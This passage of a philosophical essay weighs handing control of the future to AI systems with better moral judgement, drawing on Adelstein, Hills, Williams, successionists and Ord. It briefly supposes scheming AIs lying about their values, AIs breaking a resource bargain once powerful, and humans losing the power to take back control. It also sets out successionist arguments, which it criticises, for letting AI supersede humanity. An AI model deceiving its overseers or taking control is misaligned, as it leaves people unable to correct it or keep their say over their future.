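How values change also matters. A grandmother may accept that her descendants will disagree with her about almost everything, and still want them to reach their views by living their own lives and arguing with each other. Adelstein likewise prefers values that change through moral reflection to values that win because they spread efficiently. Someone who wants values to change through human reflection is not trying to lock any values in.

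### Asking the AI whether its values are right

AIs could reflect for a long time and come to endorse something that has no objective value. Adelstein says people could find out whether this had happened by asking the AI, once they were confident that it was good at philosophy. An AI that can discover moral truths should also be able to tell whether there are any.

The answer would be informative only if an AI with the wrong values would have answered differently. A scheming AI would lie, but the alignment condition is there to exclude schemers. The harder case is an honest AI that is mistaken. Suppose AIs with the right values say that their values are right 95 per cent of the time, and honest AIs with the wrong values say so 90 per cent of the time. If we start out thinking that the two kinds are equally likely, hearing "yes" should raise our confidence that this AI's values are right only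 from 50 to about 51 per cent. (Carlsmith's paperclip enthusiast would also say yes.)

Whether humans should defer therefore depends almost entirely on the earlier assurance that the AI is good at philosophy, which the credentials problem makes hard to get. Philosophers could confirm that an AI makes subtle distinctions and finds flaws in their arguments. But they disagree about whether moral realism is true, so they could not check its answer to that question as they might check a proof.

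On Forethought's podcast, Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discussed training several AIs to weigh evidence in different ways and seeing whether they reached the same moral views. This would be better than asking one AI, especially if the AIs had learned from different material. They also discussed having AIs design the tests for other AIs, but Moorhouse doubted that such self-evaluation would work well enough.

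Asking an AI would still be useful if people wanted its reasons as well as its verdict. An honest AI might point out that its whole case rested on one intuition, or that it could not rule out anti-realism. Adelstein would then want it to pursue a compromise between human values. But a commenter on Forethought's site objects that the AI might never settle whether realism is true, and would have to divide its efforts between the objective good and that compromise without knowing how much weight to give each. The commenter, who voted for Brexit and is tired of hearing wrong explanations of why, also doubts that enough data exists for even a superintelligence to work out people's values.

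### Doing right without seeing why

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (Hills, 2009), the philosopher Alison Hills argues that adults have strong reasons to reach their own moral judgements instead of taking an expert's word, even when the expert is reliable. Otherwise, she argues, they would lack moral understanding. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* explains that Hills takes this understanding to be a set of abilities, including giving and following moral explanations and drawing one's own moral conclusions.

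Suppose an AI tells a man that he ought to visit his estranged brother, and he goes. If his brother asks why he came, the man can only say that the AI told him to. He did the right thing, but not for the reasons that made it right. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and Sarah McGrath both think that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action.

The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that relying on testimony is often less than ideal, but denies that this makes it bad or that people would understand more if they ignored a reliable adviser. This seems right, since the man may come to see why visiting his brother mattered once he is there, and he would not have gone without the advice. When a decision is urgent and affects other people, getting it right also matters more than getting it right for the right reasons. For example,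 a patient who urgently needs a kidney will not care much whether the hospital's ethics committee could have reached its verdict without help.

Hills's objection is stronger when applied to a whole way of life. People gain moral understanding largely by making decisions and living with the results. In a handoff, the AIs would act on their own conclusions, so humans would not have to believe anything on the AIs' authority. But humans would have fewer important decisions to practise on, and after a few generations they might be much worse at judging whether the AIs were doing well.

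### Caring about particular things

Philosophers distinguish between caring about things that are in fact good and caring about goodness itself, whatever it turns out to be. A person may love forests, her children and her home town without caring about goodness itself. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that good people care directly about things like honesty and their children's welfare, and that someone whose only moral motive was to do whatever is right would be making a fetish of morality. If an AI told a woman who loves forests that the best possible future contained none, she might believe it and still not want that future.

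Adelstein replies that people already have reason to want what they would want if they knew more. Someone about to drink from a glass she doesn't know is poisoned has reason to put it down. But she already wants to stay alive, and learning about the poison would only help her do so. To act on the AI's news about forests, the other woman would have to give up something she loves for its own sake. Adelstein thinks she should, because if there are moral truths, they are by definition about what people ought to care about. That follows under the kind of realism he has in mind, but someone who accepts a view like Lewis's could answer that a world without forests isn't good for her if she would never want to want it.

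Adelstein also doubts that many people have this worry, since most people who believe in moral truths care about following them. But he says in the same essay that people have little abstract moral motivation and care mostly about what resonates with them personally. If so, many people who call themselves realists may find that they care more about their forests than about following moral truths.

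### Losing a say

A handoff would also leave people with less say over their own future. Adelstein points out that voters already hand decisions to representatives, and few people object to excluding children from elections. But voters can remove their representatives, and children can vote once they grow up. He would like an early handoff to include a legal process that lets humans take back control, though humans may have little power to enforce that right if the AIs run the courts and the power stations. On Forethought's podcast, he and Moorhouse also discussed the opposite policy, in which humans would commit in advance to not taking back control.

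His other main reply is that there could eventually be vastly more digital minds than humans, and if they can suffer, a government of humans alone would exclude almost everyone. Extending political rights to them on ordinary liberal principles would lead to a handoff of power. If digital minds are conscious, this is a strong argument for taking their interests into account, but a weaker one for letting AIs decide everything, because people can protect a group's interests without giving it control.

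Votes for digital minds would also be easy to abuse. A commenter at Forethought worries that companies and governments, which can rewrite an AI's entire mind, would produce huge numbers of digital voters who supported them. Adelstein answered that AIs under a company's control presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and that he favours handing off only to virtuous ones. The commenter replied that a company could build virtuous AIs to encourage a handoff and then seize control of them. This danger would last as long as anyone could rewrite the AIs.

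Another commenter observed that most people have almost no political power now but still run their own lives, and might run them more freely under a benevolent AI. Someone else quoted the ancient Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi on the marsh pheasant, which walks a hundred steps for a drink but would not want to be kept in a cage, even if it were treated like a king. Whether handing power to AIs would confine people in a similar way depends largely on what the AIs left them free to do.

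### Whose side to be on

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published in 2006, after his death. He denied that humans matter more than other creatures from the point of view of the universe, because he thought the universe had no point of view. He thought humans can judge what is important only from their own point of view, and he saw nothing disreputable in their caring especially about one another. He distinguished this from racism because racists usually feel the need to invent further reasons for their preference, whereas "she's a human being" can be a reason to help someone without further explanation.

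Williams imagined benevolent, far-sighted aliens who know human history well and conclude that this part of the universe would be better without humans. Some humans might be convinced, and Williams thought the right question to ask them was "Which side are you on?" Singer objected that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make anyone with doubts look like a traitor.

Singer's objection shows that loyalty is not always a good guide. But people can be loyal to humanity without approving of everything humans do. Someone could accept the aliens' criticism of factory farming, give up meat and still refuse to help them remove humanity. So Williams's argument supports resisting replacement more strongly than it supports ignoring a wiser mind's advice.

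Successionists take the other side. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes a symposium on worthy successors that Faggella organised in New York in September 2025. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and create kinds of bliss and moral value that humans could never imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? One AI researcher at the event told Samuel that he didn't mind if humans died out, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

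Faggella's torch comparison assumes that the AIs would be conscious. It also suggests that only humans or AIs can survive, though humans and conscious AIs could both exist. Giving AIs control of the future is a separate step from letting humans disappear. Adelstein says in a footnote that he prefers a worthy successor to an "eternal hominid kingdom", but he would still let humans keep the solar system.

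Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. If so, no cosmic ranking obliges humans to give way to AIs. But a successionist could accept her premise and answer that the future AIs would be someone too. Singer, who explains good as benefit to conscious beings, could add up the benefits to everyone and still conclude that a world of AIs was better. So Samuel's reply also needs something like Williams's loyalty, or the claim that existing people have a right not to be replaced. She does not want humanity to stay as it is, though. She thinks humans have always changed themselves, and she calls for a new humanism for deciding which further changes to welcome.

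Critics on the discussion site LessWrong have compared successionists to someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and more varied than real ones. A person who loves the forest may be unable to list everything that is good about it, so a replacement that improves every item on her list could still lose what she loved. Defenders of successionism answered that this is just a badly designed replacement, and that many people would be delighted with one that had trees as tall as redwoods, more wildlife and no mosquitoes. The example is a good reason to distrust a successor designed to score highly on a short definition of value, but it does not show that no successor could be better.

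### Between handing over and refusing

One option for people who reject both a handoff and permanent human rule is to wait. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, on a "Long Reflection" about what kind of future to aim for. Waiting would lose us little space, as Ord estimates that the part of the universe we could ever affect shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. A thousand years of reflection would then mean a loss of one part in five million, whereas on Adelstein's guesses, choosing the wrong values could mean a loss of more than 90 per cent. But it would be hard to stop everyone from acting in the meantime. A single company or country that went ahead could settle the matter for everyone else, and any authority strong enough to prevent this might never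 give up its power.

Another option is to divide the universe. Adelstein suggests that humans could control the solar system and a generous share of other resources, while reflective AIs used the rest to do as much good as possible. Under Bostrom's compromise, humans would keep only the Milky Way, which would leave the AIs about a hundred billion galaxies. Häggström thinks it would be monstrous to keep even one galaxy that could otherwise do so much good, a view that shocked one participant in the reading group *Superintelligence 24* (KatjaGrace, 2015).

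Division works best for people who care mainly about what happens near them. Another member of KatjaGrace's group pointed out that some moralities cannot coexist even in different galaxies. Someone who thinks that only preventing suffering matters will not accept a distant galaxy devoted to noble struggle. Humans would also need assurance that the AIs would keep the bargain once they were powerful enough to break it.

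Humans could instead enhance themselves first, so that people who had once held human values would judge posthuman ones. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested idealising people in small steps, each of which they approve before taking the next. This resembles Blackford's advice to begin with moderate enhancements and carries the same risk of drift. It could also leave many people behind. A biologist at Faggella's symposium told Vox that only a select group would make the transition. If machines improve much faster than people can, the important decisions may come before the enhanced judges are ready.

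The most cautious course is to use AI only as an adviser. Adelstein thinks this would waste its abilities, like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison is unfair, because Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, while humans and AIs might disagree about what to aim for. Adelstein argues more convincingly that people would ignore the most important advice. They accept the moral changes they mind least, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones they are most reluctant to correct. But people would also be most reluctant to follow an AI's worst advice, so a veto would block that too.

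A veto works only if people use it. In experiments by Landes and colleagues, people followed an AI's advice about everyday dilemmas whether or not it came with reasons. A government that always followed its AI advisers' recommendations would have handed over its decisions without choosing to. Governments could guard against this by requiring officials to write down their own views before seeing the AI's, and to explain publicly any change of mind.
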